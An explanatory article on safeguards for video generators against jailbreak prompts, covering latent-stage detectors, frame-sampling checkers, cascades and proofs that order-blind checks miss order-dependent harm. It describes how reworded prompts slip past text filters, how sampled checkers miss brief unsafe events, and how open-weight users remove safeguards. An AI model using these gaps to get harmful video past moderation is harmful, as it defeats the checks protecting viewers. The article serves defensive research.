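# Defenses that act during and after video generation against jailbreak prompts

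## How a video generator works and where a safeguard can act

A video generator is a machine-learning system that turns a written description, the prompt, into a short clip. Text-to-video (T2V) models work from the prompt alone, while image-to-video (I2V) models also take a starting image. Companies offer these models as online services, and some developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Providers commonly forbid some output, such as sexual material or graphic violence.

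A jailbreak prompt is worded to make a generator produce content that its safeguards are meant to prevent. The usual first safeguard is a text filter that rejects prompts containing listed words, but a prompt that describes a forbidden scene in harmless words gets past it. Developers and researchers have therefore built safeguards that act while the model is generating the video or after it has finished. What these safeguards can do depends mostly on the stage at which they act.

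### From prompt to clip

One example of a video generator is Wan, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its technical report, *Wan* (2025), includes a sample prompt for a shot in which the camera follows a motorboat chasing dolphins.

A language model rewrites this prompt before the video model receives it. Users tend to write a few words, but the video model was trained on long captions, so the rewriter adds a documentary style, a driver in a life jacket and helmet, a bright sky and a tracking shot. It is instructed to add detail without changing the meaning. Even so, a filter placed before the rewriter checks a different text from one placed after it.

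Next, a text encoder converts the rewritten prompt into a text embedding, a sequence of 512 vectors that represents its meaning. The rest of the pipeline uses these vectors instead of the words.

The model works on a latent instead of directly on pixels. A latent is a compressed array of numbers that a separate network, the decoder, can expand into frames. Wan's latent has about a quarter as many frames as the video and an eighth of its height and width, with 16 numbers at each position. A five-second clip of 81 frames at 1280×720 becomes 21 latent frames of 160×90 positions. The first represents the opening frame, which Wan compresses only in space, and each of the other 20 represents four frames. The latent contains about 4.8 million numbers, compared with 224 million pixel values in the video.

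The latent starts as random noise. The particular draw of noise is the render seed, and the same prompt gives a different clip for each seed. A diffusion transformer then removes the noise a little at a time. It cuts the latent into small patches, 75,600 of them for the dolphin clip, and passes them through a stack of layers. The activations inside a layer are its hidden state. Self-attention relates patches to each other across space and time, which keeps the boat consistent from frame to frame, and cross-attention relates patches to the text embedding. (*Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers* (2025) describes models that instead join text and video into one long sequence.) The sampler, the routine that runs the loop, uses the transformer's prediction to determine which part of the latent to remove. Each round is a denoising step, and Wan typically takes about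 50. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into the clip's 81 frames.

This description is still mostly current. *Count Once, Carry Through* (November 2026) builds on Wan models with the same encoder, transformer and decoder.

### The clean-latent estimate

Several detectors depend on a quantity that falls out of the arithmetic of denoising. To train a diffusion model, developers take the latent of a real video, $x_0$, and mix it with random noise, $e$. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, write the mixture as

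$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,e$$

where $a_t$ runs from nearly 1 (almost clean) down to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). The network receives $x_t$ and learns to predict $e$. During generation nobody knows $x_0$, but the network supplies a prediction of the noise, $e_\theta(x_t, t, c)$, with $c$ standing for the text embedding. Solving the equation for $x_0$ then gives

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\;e_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

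This is the clean-latent estimate: the model's guess, at an unfinished step, of what the final latent will be. The sampler needs it anyway. In the deterministic version of the method by Song and colleagues, each new latent is the estimate mixed with a smaller dose of the predicted noise:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\;e_\theta(x_t,t,c)$$

A detector can therefore use the estimate without extra computation. It only has to run its own classifier and, if that classifier needs pictures, decode the estimate first. Because this sampler adds no new randomness during generation, the unfinished latent and the prompt together determine the finished clip.

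The estimate is poor at first. Many different videos could correspond to the same very noisy latent, and as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, even a perfectly trained network can only predict their average, which is blurry. Dividing by $\sqrt{a_t}$ also multiplies any error in the noise prediction by $\sqrt{(1-a_t)/a_t}$, which is about 10 at $a_t = 0.01$ and a third at $a_t = 0.9$. Early steps settle the overall structure and later ones add detail, so the dolphin clip should probably show a bright band over a dark one well before it shows the shape of a dolphin.

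The computation needed for denoising grows in proportion to the number of steps. Stopping a 50-step clip after step 10 therefore saves about four fifths of it, but the classifier has to judge a much worse picture than it would have at step 30. Newer models offer fewer points at which to stop. Pika-H3-Flex, an image-to-video model whose weights Pika Labs published in October 2026, samples in six steps, according to gen-ai.news' *Pika-Labs releases Pika-H3-Flex open weights on Hugging Face* (2026). A detector for that model has at most five unfinished latents to examine.

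Wan uses a different mixing rule, flow matching, in which the latent is a straight-line blend of clean latent and noise, $x_s = s\,x_0 + (1-s)\,e$. Here $s$ is the share of clean latent, and $x_0$ is still the clean latent, although Wan's report uses that symbol for the noise. The network predicts the velocity $v = x_0 - e$, and the estimate becomes $\hat{x}_0 = x_s + (1-s)\,v$. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) gives the general form of both estimates, which subtracts the noise at its current scale and then divides by the current scale of the signal.

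### Classifier-free guidance

A network that simply follows its training tends to honor the prompt loosely. Most samplers therefore run it twice at every step on the same latent. The conditional branch receives the text embedding. The unconditional branch receives a null input, written $\varnothing$, which stands for no prompt at all. The sampler combines the two predictions:

$$\tilde{e} = e_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\bigl(e_\theta(x_t,t,c) - e_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\bigr)$$

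The difference in the large parentheses is the prompt's contribution, here what distinguishes a video of a boat, sea and dolphins from video in general. Setting $w = 0$ ignores the prompt, $w = 1$ gives the conditional branch alone, and larger values exaggerate the prompt's contribution. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced the method and trains both branches in one network by replacing the condition with the null input in a random fraction of training examples. Its $w$ is one less than the $w$ above, so guidance strengths from different papers may need converting before they are compared.

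Guidance, in the broad sense of combining several noise predictions to move sampling toward or away from a concept, can also be used for safety. A designer can compute one more prediction from text that names an unsafe concept and push the sample away from that concept, which requires another pass through the network.

An older method used the gradient of a separate classifier instead of the second branch. Ho and Salimans pointed out that sampling along this gradient resembles an adversarial attack on the classifier, so a high score from that classifier may mean only that the sample fools it. The same concern applies to any study that uses one safety classifier both to guide video generation and to grade the result.

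The two branches also complicate any safeguard that alters the network's hidden states. Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling The REINS*, apply their change to both branches. If the change shifts each branch's prediction by $d$, the formula shifts the combined prediction by $d$ too. Changing only the conditional branch would shift the combined prediction by $w\,d$, which is several times too much at common settings. Changing only the unconditional branch would shift it by $(1-w)\,d$, which points the wrong way when $w$ is above 1.

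### Where a safeguard can attach

In *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation*, Pang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) sort defenses by the access they need to the model's internals. Model-free defenses need none. Model-read defenses inspect values inside the model without changing anything. Model-write defenses alter the weights or the way the model samples. A defense can act at five points in the process of making the dolphin clip.

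| Point | What is there for the dolphin clip | What a safeguard can do | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One sentence, or its long rewrite | Refuse it or reword it | Model-free |
| Text embedding | 512 vectors | Classify it, or shift it away from an unsafe concept | Read or write |
| Latent | 21×90×160 positions, at each of about 50 steps | Classify the clean-latent estimate and stop, or change the noise prediction by guidance | Read or write |
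| Hidden state | 75,600 vectors per layer, at every step | Classify it, or steer it | Read or write |
| Decoded frames | 81 images | Block the clip | Model-free |

Steering means changing hidden states or attention during sampling without changing the weights. It counts as model-write because it changes what the model produces. Two kinds of tool act at the last point. A frame-sampled checker runs an image classifier on some frames and blocks the clip if it flags any of them, while a video-level guardrail judges the frames together against a safety policy. In an image-to-video model, a safeguard can also act on the starting image.

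Pang and colleagues argue for the middle option because adversarial wording can get past a prompt filter, a check on finished video has to wait for the whole generation, and changing the model can reduce quality and take training time. Kundu and colleagues also reject filtering prompts or finished videos, but they conclude that a defense should alter the generation itself, because a filter leaves the model just as capable of producing unsafe video. The two groups disagree partly about what a user should receive. A model-read defense can only pass or block a clip, while a model-write defense can return a different, safe one. If a model-write defense wrongly alters a harmless user's video, the user may see no sign of the change.

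Most of these ideas began with image generators and are harder to apply to video. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, measured about 90 watt-hours for one short clip from the smaller Wan 2.1 model, roughly thirty times their figure for an image. Checking only after generation therefore wastes far more energy when the rejected output is a video. A clip also has dozens or hundreds of frames to check, and their order can make it harmful even if the same frames would be harmless when shuffled.

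### Two kinds of attacker

The user of a hosted service chooses the prompt and gets back a clip or a refusal. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, assume an attacker with no access to the weights, the sampler or the filters, and so do Pang and colleagues. This limits the attacker, who can still learn a little from each refusal and use a search program to choose the next prompt accordingly. The attacker can also test prompts on an open-weight model and send the service only those that worked there.

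Someone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machine and control all the code around it. They can leave out detectors, guidance, steering and output checks. Only safeguards trained into the weights come with the download, and further training may remove those. Kundu and colleagues present steering as a remedy for open-weight models, most of which, they write, lack built-in safety mechanisms. Steering suits a company that hosts such a model for others, but someone who runs the model themselves can remove it.

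Either attacker may be adaptive, meaning that they know which defense is in place and design or search for inputs that defeat it. Stopping a fixed list of old jailbreak prompts does not show that a defense can stop an adaptive attacker.

### Measuring success and harm to ordinary users

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of targets, that yield unsafe video despite the defense. A target is one piece of forbidden content that the attacker wants. The two rates can differ widely. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries every target 20 times succeeds on 64% of them. Real attempts are not independent, since attacks on some targets never succeed and attacks on others nearly always do, but an ASR means little without the number of attempts per target.

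The basic measures of a detector are its true-positive rate, the share of unsafe clips it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless clips it flags. Most detectors output a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a clip counts as unsafe. A lower threshold catches more unsafe clips but also flags more harmless ones. Cao and colleagues set the threshold to give a fixed false-positive rate on harmless clips, so that detectors can be compared. Another common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random unsafe clip scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

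A detector can look more accurate on a test set than it would be in use. Pang and colleagues test on equal numbers of safe and unsafe clips, which is reasonable for comparing settings but very different from ordinary traffic. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 would yield unsafe video, and its detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The detector would be 92.5% accurate on a balanced test. On the service, it would catch 90 unsafe clips and block 4,995 harmless ones, so about 98% of the clips it blocked would be harmless.

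Over-blocking means refusing, stopping or altering harmless requests. The false-positive rate counts refusals and stopped clips but not alterations. A steering method that never refuses a request has no false positives by this measure, but it may still give a user who asked for a dolphin a clip of an empty sea. To detect alterations, a study has to generate clips from the same harmless prompts and seeds with and without the defense, then compare the two sets for quality and for how well they match the prompts.

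## What can be proved about checks that ignore frame order

A video might show a person climbing over a railing toward a drop. Played backward, the same frames show the person climbing back to safety. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, Cao and colleagues prove that a checker that ignores frame order must give both videos the same verdict. The proofs hold for any image classifier, however accurate.

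### Why shuffling changes nothing

Write a clip as $V=(f_1,\dots,f_N)$, where $N$ is the number of frames. An image classifier gives each frame a score $s(f_t)$ between 0 (harmless) and 1 (unsafe). A dense checker scores every frame, keeps the highest score,

$$b(V)=\max_{1\le t\le N} s(f_t),$$

and blocks the clip if $b(V)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

Shuffling the frames of $V$ gives a clip $V_\pi$. The classifier scores each frame separately, so shuffling changes only the order of the scores. Their maximum does not depend on that order, so $b(V_\pi)=b(V)$, and the checker either passes both clips or blocks both. For example, if four frames score 0.12, 0.31, 0.08 and 0.22, the maximum is 0.31 in all 24 possible orders.

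A checker can also combine the frames before it judges them. It turns each frame into a feature vector $\psi(f_t)$, merges the vectors with an operation that ignores order, such as averaging, and runs a classifier $\Phi$ on the result:

$$g(V)=\Phi\Bigl(\bigoplus_{t=1}^{N}\psi(f_t)\Bigr)$$

Shuffling doesn't change the individual vectors, so the merged vector stays the same. $\Phi$ then gets the same input and returns the same score, so $g(V_\pi)=g(V)$. The dense checker is a special case of this design in which $\psi$ is the frame score, the merging operation is the maximum, and $\Phi$ returns its input unchanged.

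The second result still holds if a checker pools the frames in a more sophisticated way, as long as it ignores their order. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a theorem by Zaheer and colleagues about continuous functions of a fixed number of items. If such a function ignores the order of the items, one can approximate it as closely as one likes by transforming each item, adding up the results and transforming the sum. So essentially every checker that ignores frame order has the form of $g$.

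### The harmful clip and its harmless shuffle

Let $h(V)$ measure how harmful a clip is to someone who watches it in order, and count a clip as harmful when $h(V)>\theta$. Harm depends on order when some shuffle removes it:

$$h(V)>\theta\ge h(V_\pi)$$

An order-blind checker gives a harmful clip $V$ and its harmless shuffle $V_\pi$ the same score, so no threshold can separate them. If an operator lowers the threshold until the checker blocks the clip, it will also block the shuffle.

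A service could block both the dangerous film and a random shuffle of its frames without inconveniencing users, because nobody asks a video generator for shuffled footage. The result matters when the same frames in another order, or very similar frames, make a clip that people do want, such as the person climbing back over the railing. The dense checker has a worse problem, because it can block the dangerous film only by scoring at least one individual frame above $\tau$. It will then block every other clip containing that frame, including one of a person who merely stands beside the railing.

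The result also assumes that the shuffled clip is harmless. In the study by Cao and colleagues, viewers still wanted to block 16.0% of the shuffled clips, compared with 4.6% of shuffled harmless controls. The assumption therefore holds for the majority verdict on a clip, but not for every viewer.

### Unsafe frames that nobody inspects

The frame-sampled checker that Cao and colleagues modeled on existing practice scores only 8 of a clip's 97 frames. The first proof does not apply to this checker, because its result can depend on frame order. Shuffling a clip can move an unsafe frame into one of the eight inspected positions, so the checker can pass the original and block the shuffled version. It fails for the simpler reason that it can miss an unsafe frame outside those positions.

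Call the set of inspected frames $I$ and their highest score $b_I(V)$. Two sets of harmful clips then need separate names:

$$\Gamma_{\text{sample}}=\{V: h(V)>\theta,\; b_I(V)\le\tau\}$$

$$\Gamma_{\text{strict}}=\{V: h(V)>\theta,\; b(V)\le\tau\}$$

The sampled gap, $\Gamma_{\text{sample}}$, contains every harmful clip that passes the eight-frame check. The strict gap, $\Gamma_{\text{strict}}$, contains every harmful clip that would pass even if the checker scored all 97 frames. Since $b_I(V)$ never exceeds $b(V)$, the strict gap lies inside the sampled gap, and a clip in the strict gap passes no matter which frames the checker samples.

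Whether a clip is in the strict gap depends on the classifier and the threshold. Cao and colleagues used the image classifier Q16 and set $\tau$ at 0.45 from only 30 harmless clips. When they resampled those clips, the threshold ranged from 0.28 to 0.88, and a clip that is in the strict gap at 0.88 may not be in it at 0.28. A better classifier can also shrink the gap. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL flagged seven of 29 strict-gap clips when shown them one frame at a time. But the proof applies to Qwen2.5-VL used this way, as it does to Q16.

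How likely is the sampled checker to miss a brief event? Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, give a bound. If an unsafe event lasts $d$ consecutive frames and the checker inspects $k$ of $N$, then

$$P(\text{at least one inspected frame shows the event})\le\frac{kd}{N}$$

They do not spell out the argument. If an event lasts $d$ of a clip's $N$ frames, a randomly placed inspected frame lands in it with probability $d/N$, so the chance that at least one of $k$ inspected frames does is at most $kd/N$. For a four-frame event, which lasts about a sixth of a second in these clips, the bound is $8\times4/97$, or about 33%, so the checker misses such an event at least two times in three.

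The bound is not a pessimistic one. *VideoNexus* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about long videos, gives the exact probability for evenly spaced frames with a random starting point. With a spacing of $\Delta$ frames, at least $m$ of the inspected frames fall inside the event with probability

$$\min\bigl(1,\max(0,\;d/\Delta-m+1)\bigr)$$

For $m=1$ and $\Delta=N/k$ this equals $kd/N$ whenever that is below 1. The result changes slightly if the checker always inspects the same frames and the event can start anywhere. A four-frame event has 94 possible starting points in a 97-frame clip, and each of the eight inspected frames catches at most four of them, so the limit becomes $32/94$, or 34%. If the inspected frames include the first and last, those two catch only one starting point each, and the true figure is $26/94$, or 28%.

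Coverage improves quickly as a checker inspects more frames. If it inspects every fourth frame, 24 in all, it cannot miss an event that lasts four frames. It needs to inspect all 97 only when an event may last a single frame.

### What dense checking repairs

Cao and colleagues rescored every frame of 107 clips that had passed the eight-frame check but that their automatic judge had labeled harmful. Q16 found an unsafe frame in 35 of them, among the 89 frames per clip it had not inspected before. The other 72 passed on all 97 frames, so no further frame scoring at that threshold would catch them.

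Because $b(V)$ is never below $b_I(V)$, a dense checker at an unchanged threshold flags at least as many harmless clips as the sampled one. An operator who wants to keep the old false-positive rate may have to raise the threshold, which reduces the gain in detection.

Some harms that span several frames do not depend on the order of the frames. In *Distributed Implicit Harm*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a broader class, in which every part of a video is harmless alone but some combination of two or more parts is harmful. For example, a video that puts two scenes together to make an insulting comparison may be just as insulting with the scenes swapped. A worst-frame checker would miss this harm because each frame is harmless alone. A checker that pools the frames receives evidence from both scenes, so the proofs do not rule out success. However, Wang and colleagues tested more than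 30 multimodal models that can read frames together, and none detected as many as 45% of such videos without special training.

| Where the harm lies | Worst score of 8 frames | Worst score of all 97 | All frames pooled without order | Frames read in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one frame | Caught only if that frame is inspected | Caught, if the classifier recognizes it | Can be caught | Can be caught, if that frame is inspected |
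| In a combination of harmless frames | Missed | Missed | Can be caught | Can be caught |
| In the order of harmless frames | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless the shuffle is blocked too | Can be caught, if the frames show the order |

The condition in the last cell matters because a checker that reads order can still receive too few frames to determine it. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Caved or Convinced*, built pairs of videos in which the same two events happen in opposite orders. When the sampled frames miss both events, the two videos supply the same input, so no model can answer differently for them. Their condition for this is the coverage bound given earlier, under which an evenly spaced sample can miss an event only when $kd/N$ is below 1.

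Even frames that capture both events may not show which came first. In one example from *EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), the early frames show a lamp off and a notebook closed, and the late frames show the lamp on and the notebook open. Both changes happened, but their order can't be determined without frames from in between. Models often guess anyway. Among the 16 open-weight configurations that Feng and colleagues tested, the best declined to answer on 83% of the inputs that left the order open.

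The *VideoNexus* formula gives a rough idea of how sampling limits an order-aware checker. Suppose the checker needs two frames from inside an event to recognize a movement. If it samples eight of 97 frames, it never gets two from an event of 12 frames or fewer (about half a second), and it is guaranteed two only when the event lasts at least about a second.

### A cheap screen in front of a stronger verifier

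An order-aware model is expensive to run on every clip. One remedy is a cascade, in which a cheap screen scores everything and calls the expensive verifier only when its score $q(V)$ reaches a threshold $\lambda$. Let $v(V)$ be 1 if the verifier would block the clip and 0 if it would pass it. The decision of the cascade is

$$a(V)=\mathbf{1}[q(V)\ge\lambda]\cdot v(V)$$

where the bracket equals 1 when the screen calls the verifier and 0 otherwise. Multiplying $v(V)$ by 0 or 1 can never make it larger, so the cascade blocks nothing that the verifier would not have blocked by itself. It lets through everything the verifier would miss, plus whatever the verifier would have caught but never received. If the verifier would catch 95 of 100 harmful clips and the screen forwards 90 of the 100, the cascade catches between 85 and 90.

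The same inequality also means that the cascade cannot wrongly block a clip that the verifier would have passed, which benefits harmless users. Both effects appear in the streaming tests by Cao and colleagues. With the cascade, viewers saw 2.35 harmful frames per unsafe stream, compared with 0.91 when the verifier checked every chunk. But the cascade stopped 0.4% of harmless streams, compared with 1.8% for the verifier.

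This limit on a cascade is relative to running the same verifier on every clip. An operator with a fixed budget might still do better with a cascade around a strong verifier than with a weak verifier run on every clip. The limit also does not apply to a service that blocks a clip when either component flags it. Such a service catches every harmful clip that either component would catch, but it also blocks every harmless clip that either would flag.

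The screen can ignore frame order to some extent, because flagging a harmless clip adds only one call to the verifier and the operator can set $\lambda$ low. In the same streaming tests, a screen that ignored frame order did about as well as one that used it. However, a harmful clip never reaches the verifier if the screen detects nothing unusual in its pooled frames.

### Where the proofs stop

Many video encoders attach position information to each frame before combining them. Each feature vector then depends on both the frame and its place in the clip, so shuffling the frames changes the vectors and the second proof no longer applies. Measurements are needed to determine whether such an encoder uses the order at all.

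Cao and colleagues measured how frame order affects X-CLIP, an encoder that scores how well a video matches a text. They took 168 real clips from six classes of vigorous action and shuffled the frames of each clip eight times. The average score was 0.2429 for the originals and 0.2430 for the shuffles, and the score separated the two with an AUC of 0.499, no better than guessing. The difference was statistically detectable, so X-CLIP's score is almost, but not completely, insensitive to frame order in this test. The test covered only one encoder's matching score on one kind of footage, and a classifier trained on the same encoder's features might recover more of the order.

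Training seems to affect whether a screen uses frame order. Cao and colleagues trained one version of the screen in the streaming tests to score harmful chunks above shuffled copies of themselves. On chunks it had not seen in training, it did so 81.9% of the time. A version trained without that objective did so 39.8% of the time, although both versions received the same position information.

The propositions would also hold if no generator ever produced a clip in the strict gap, so Cao and colleagues generated clips and scored every frame to find out whether any did. Unmodified benchmark prompts produced clips in the strict gap for a quarter of the targets that involved a sequence of actions.

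## Experiments with detectors that read the unfinished video

A detector that reads the clean-latent estimate can save compute by stopping a harmful clip before it is fully generated. But if the detector classifies clips too early, it will miss harmful ones or stop harmless ones.

Researchers have tested this trade mostly on image generators, which are cheaper to run. Two of the studies in this section used video.

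### Latent Variable Defense

Pang and colleagues introduced Latent Variable Defense (LVD) in 2024 and presented it at NDSS, a security conference, in 2025. LVD is a model-read defense that examines the first $\eta$ of the sampler's usual 50 denoising steps.

At each watched step, LVD computes the clean-latent estimate and gives it to a classifier trained for that step alone. The classifier returns a verdict $s_i$, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. After $\eta$ steps, LVD stops the clip if

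$$\sum_{i=1}^{\eta} s_i \ge \lambda\,\eta$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of unsafe verdicts needed. Suppose LVD watches five steps and the verdicts are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1. With $\lambda=0.6$ it needs three unsafe verdicts, has four, and stops the clip. With $\lambda=1$ it needs all five, so the single safe verdict at step 2 lets the clip through. Pang and colleagues use a vote because verdicts from single steps fluctuate.

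They also describe a running version that compares the number of unsafe votes so far with $\lambda$ times the number of steps so far. An operator who applied this rule from the first step would stop every clip whose first verdict was unsafe, since one vote out of one satisfies any $\lambda$. Waiting until the count reaches $\lambda\eta$ is safer because later verdicts can no longer change the result. With $\eta=20$ and $\lambda=0.6$, that takes at least 12 steps.

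Each classifier consists of VideoMAE, a network pretrained on video, with new layers on top. Pang and colleagues trained 250 classifiers per generator, one for each combination of 50 steps and five categories of unsafe content (distorted or weird, terrifying, pornographic, violent or bloody, and political). Each took less than ten minutes to train, so a full set takes up to about 42 hours. Adding a category requires another classifier for every watched step.

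The researchers tested LVD on MagicTime, AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter. All three extend versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and newer video models have since superseded them. Each generator's test set held between 203 and 307 unsafe clips and an equal number of harmless ones. Paid raters labeled the MagicTime clips, and the researchers used those labels as a guide for labeling the other two sets. Each cell in the table gives the true-positive rate, the share of unsafe clips that LVD flagged, followed by the true-negative rate, the share of harmless clips that it passed.

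| Generator | First step only | First 5 steps, all verdicts unsafe | First 20 steps, at least 60% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagicTime | 0.95 / 0.68 | 0.87 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| AnimateDiff | 0.98 / 0.73 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.88 |
| VideoCrafter | 0.89 / 0.54 | 0.75 / 0.93 | 0.94 / 0.87 |

Deciding from the first step alone would stop 46% of harmless clips on VideoCrafter, which Pang and colleagues attribute to early estimates that do not yet show recognizable objects. Requiring five unsafe verdicts in a row removes most of these errors, but LVD then misses a quarter of the unsafe VideoCrafter clips. Requiring 20 in a row lowers the true-positive rate further, to 0.66. The 20-step vote does better because it tolerates a few wrong verdicts in either direction. These results are probably slightly optimistic, since Pang and colleagues picked the best of three values of $\lambda$ using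 the same clips they used to measure accuracy.

LVD also needs to vote over more denoising steps to detect rare categories accurately. Only 39 MagicTime clips were political, and when LVD checked few steps, it detected political clips less accurately than other categories on all three generators. With 20 steps, its accuracy on political clips was close to 0.95.

### What early stopping saves

Pang and colleagues claim a tenfold reduction in computation, which applies at $\eta=5$, where a stopped clip has used a tenth of its denoising steps. LVD is most accurate at $\eta=20$, where a stopped clip has used up to 40% of its steps and the reduction is between 2.5-fold and about fourfold, depending on how soon the vote is settled.

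The tenfold figure also leaves out the detector's own computation. The paper's text describes classifiers that take the latent estimate as input, but the printed algorithm first decodes the estimate into frames. Decoding would fit the choice of VideoMAE, which takes frames as input, and the listed training resolution of 512×512. If LVD does decode, each watched step adds a pass through the decoder and then up to five classifiers, which can require substantial computation. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, first scored decoded estimates from an image generator with two existing safety checkers. They then trained a small network to predict the score from the latent, because repeated decoding and calls to an outside moderation service required too many resources.

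LVD also saves computation only on the clips it stops. If one request in a hundred is unsafe, stopping 87% of the unsafe ones after five steps saves about 0.8% of a service's denoising, while every harmless request still goes through the extra decoding and classification. Early stopping therefore makes more sense for a service under heavy attack than for one with ordinary traffic, unless the detector needs very little computation.

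For comparison with LVD, Pang and colleagues trained VideoMAE to classify finished MagicTime clips. It caught 98% of the unsafe clips but passed only 56% of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 0.77. LVD's first-step classifier reached 0.81 on the same generator. A blurry first guess is unlikely to contain more evidence than the finished clip, so the difference more likely reflects the classifiers' different thresholds. LVD's larger lead at 20 steps probably comes largely from combining 20 classifiers. A fairer comparison would use a similar ensemble on the finished clip and match the false-positive rates.

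LVD also caught most unsafe clips made with prompts from SneakyPrompt, a program that searches for wordings that get past the safety filters of image generators. With 20 watched steps, it caught between 91% and 99% of these clips, depending on the generator and the search method. With three steps, it caught as few as 78%. Pang and colleagues reported accuracy of nearly 1.0 on such prompts in a July 2024 preprint, and the conference version lowered this to above 0.90. The test is useful because LVD does not look at the wording. But SneakyPrompt had optimized its prompts against other filters, so the result does not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to LVD.

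### A probe on the finished latent of CogVideoX

A detector needs much less computation if it reads the latent without decoding it. *Latent Space Probing for Adult Content Detection in Video Generative Models* (Khatri and Prabhu, 2026) presents such a detector for CogVideoX, an open-weight video generator. The detector is a probe, a small classifier that takes a larger model's internal values as input. It runs between the last denoising step and the decoder.

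They collected 11,039 ten-second clips, 5,086 from adult websites and 5,953 from YouTube, passed them through CogVideoX and trained two versions of the probe on the resulting latents. The better version has 11.3 million parameters. On the 1,103 test clips, its precision, the share of flagged clips that were adult, was 98.63%. Its recall, or true-positive rate, was 95.99%, and its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 97.29%. These numbers imply that it wrongly flagged between 1% and 2% of the YouTube clips. The simpler version, with 324,000 parameters, had an F1 of 83.87%. Both took about 5 milliseconds per clip.

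The design leaves three doubts about how well the probe would work in use. The first is that the probe was trained on clips of real footage, while a deployed probe would receive latents that CogVideoX had generated from noise. Khatri and Prabhu acknowledge that the two may differ. They write that performance barely dropped when they moved the probe between text-to-video, image-to-video and video-to-video generation, but they give no figures.

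Researchers working on images have taken more care here. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InGuard*, also trained a detector on latents of real pictures, since encoding a picture takes a fraction of a second and generating one takes 5 to 28 seconds. But they used these latents only for a first round of training, to teach the detector general visual features. They then trained it on latents from actual generations, because the two kinds may be distributed differently. A similar second round for CogVideoX would address much of the doubt.

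The dataset's other problem is that its two classes came from different websites. Adult films and YouTube videos differ in lighting, camera work, compression and setting, and a classifier can use any of these to separate them. The YouTube clips covered subjects such as cooking, sports, news and education, so the test barely measures performance on harmless clips that resemble adult ones, such as a massage or a medical examination. The clips came from only 91 adult and 69 YouTube videos. Khatri and Prabhu kept each source video within one split, which prevents the most obvious leak. But the test split, a tenth of the sources, has only about 16 videos, so its 1,103 clips provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. Running the probe on the non-explicit opening scenes of the adult films would be a simple way to check whether it recognizes the source, because it would then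 flag those scenes too.

It is also unclear how much of each clip the probe received. At the dimensions given in the paper, the latent for a ten-second clip contains about 5 million numbers, or 10 megabytes at 16 bits each. But according to the paper, all the stored latents total about 1.2 gigabytes, or only about 110 kilobytes per clip. One of the figures may be a misprint.

The speed comparison is also loose. Khatri and Prabhu compare their time of 5 milliseconds with 3 to 5 seconds for SafeWatch, a video-level guardrail with about 8 billion parameters, but they took the SafeWatch time from the SafeWatch paper. They did not run SafeWatch on their clips, so they have no evidence for their conclusion that the probe is more accurate. SafeWatch also covers many more kinds of harm.

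The probe runs only after the generator has completed every denoising step, so even if its accuracy carries over to generated clips, a positive verdict saves only the decoding. The study does suggest that a video latent can be classified directly with almost no computation. If this also worked at step 10 or 20, which Khatri and Prabhu did not test, it would remove the main source of LVD's overhead.

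The limitation proved in the previous section also partly applies to the probe. The probe summarizes stretches of the latent with convolutions, passes the summaries to a transformer that has no position information, and averages the output. The convolutions can capture the order of events within a few seconds, but over longer stretches the probe is close to a checker that pools frames without order. This hardly matters for detecting nudity, but it would matter for detecting a harm that builds up over a whole clip.

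### Getting around the noise

Ordinary image classifiers fail on unfinished pictures. In *FLOWGUARD*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) took latents from step 20 of 50 in nine image generators and turned them into pictures. Falconsai's widely available classifier for sexual images flagged every picture, harmful or not. It had not been trained on anything like a half-denoised picture, and the noise hid most of the features it could have recognized.

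FlowGuard is a detector built for such pictures. It starts from the current noisy latent $z_t$ instead of the clean-latent estimate, and replaces the generator's large decoder with a linear map:

$$\hat{x}_t = W z_t + b$$

Each color value in the picture $\hat{x}_t$ is then a weighted sum of latent values plus a constant. The smallest such map has 12 parameters, enough for one weight per pairing of four latent channels with three colors. Yang and colleagues fitted maps on as few as 100 pairs of latents and pictures. The maps produce small, rough pictures that still show the scene. In the team's measurements, a linear map took 0.2 seconds, compared with 8.1 seconds for the full decoder, and cut peak memory use by more than 97%.

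FlowGuard then blurs the picture slightly, which suppresses fine-grained noise and keeps large shapes. Its classifier was trained on nearly finished pictures first and moved to noisier ones in four stages. Without this staged training, it did well only around steps 20 to 25 and got worse on later, cleaner pictures, presumably because it had learned how pictures look at only one noise level. On the five generators used in training, FlowGuard's F1 at step 20 was between 0.86 and 0.90.

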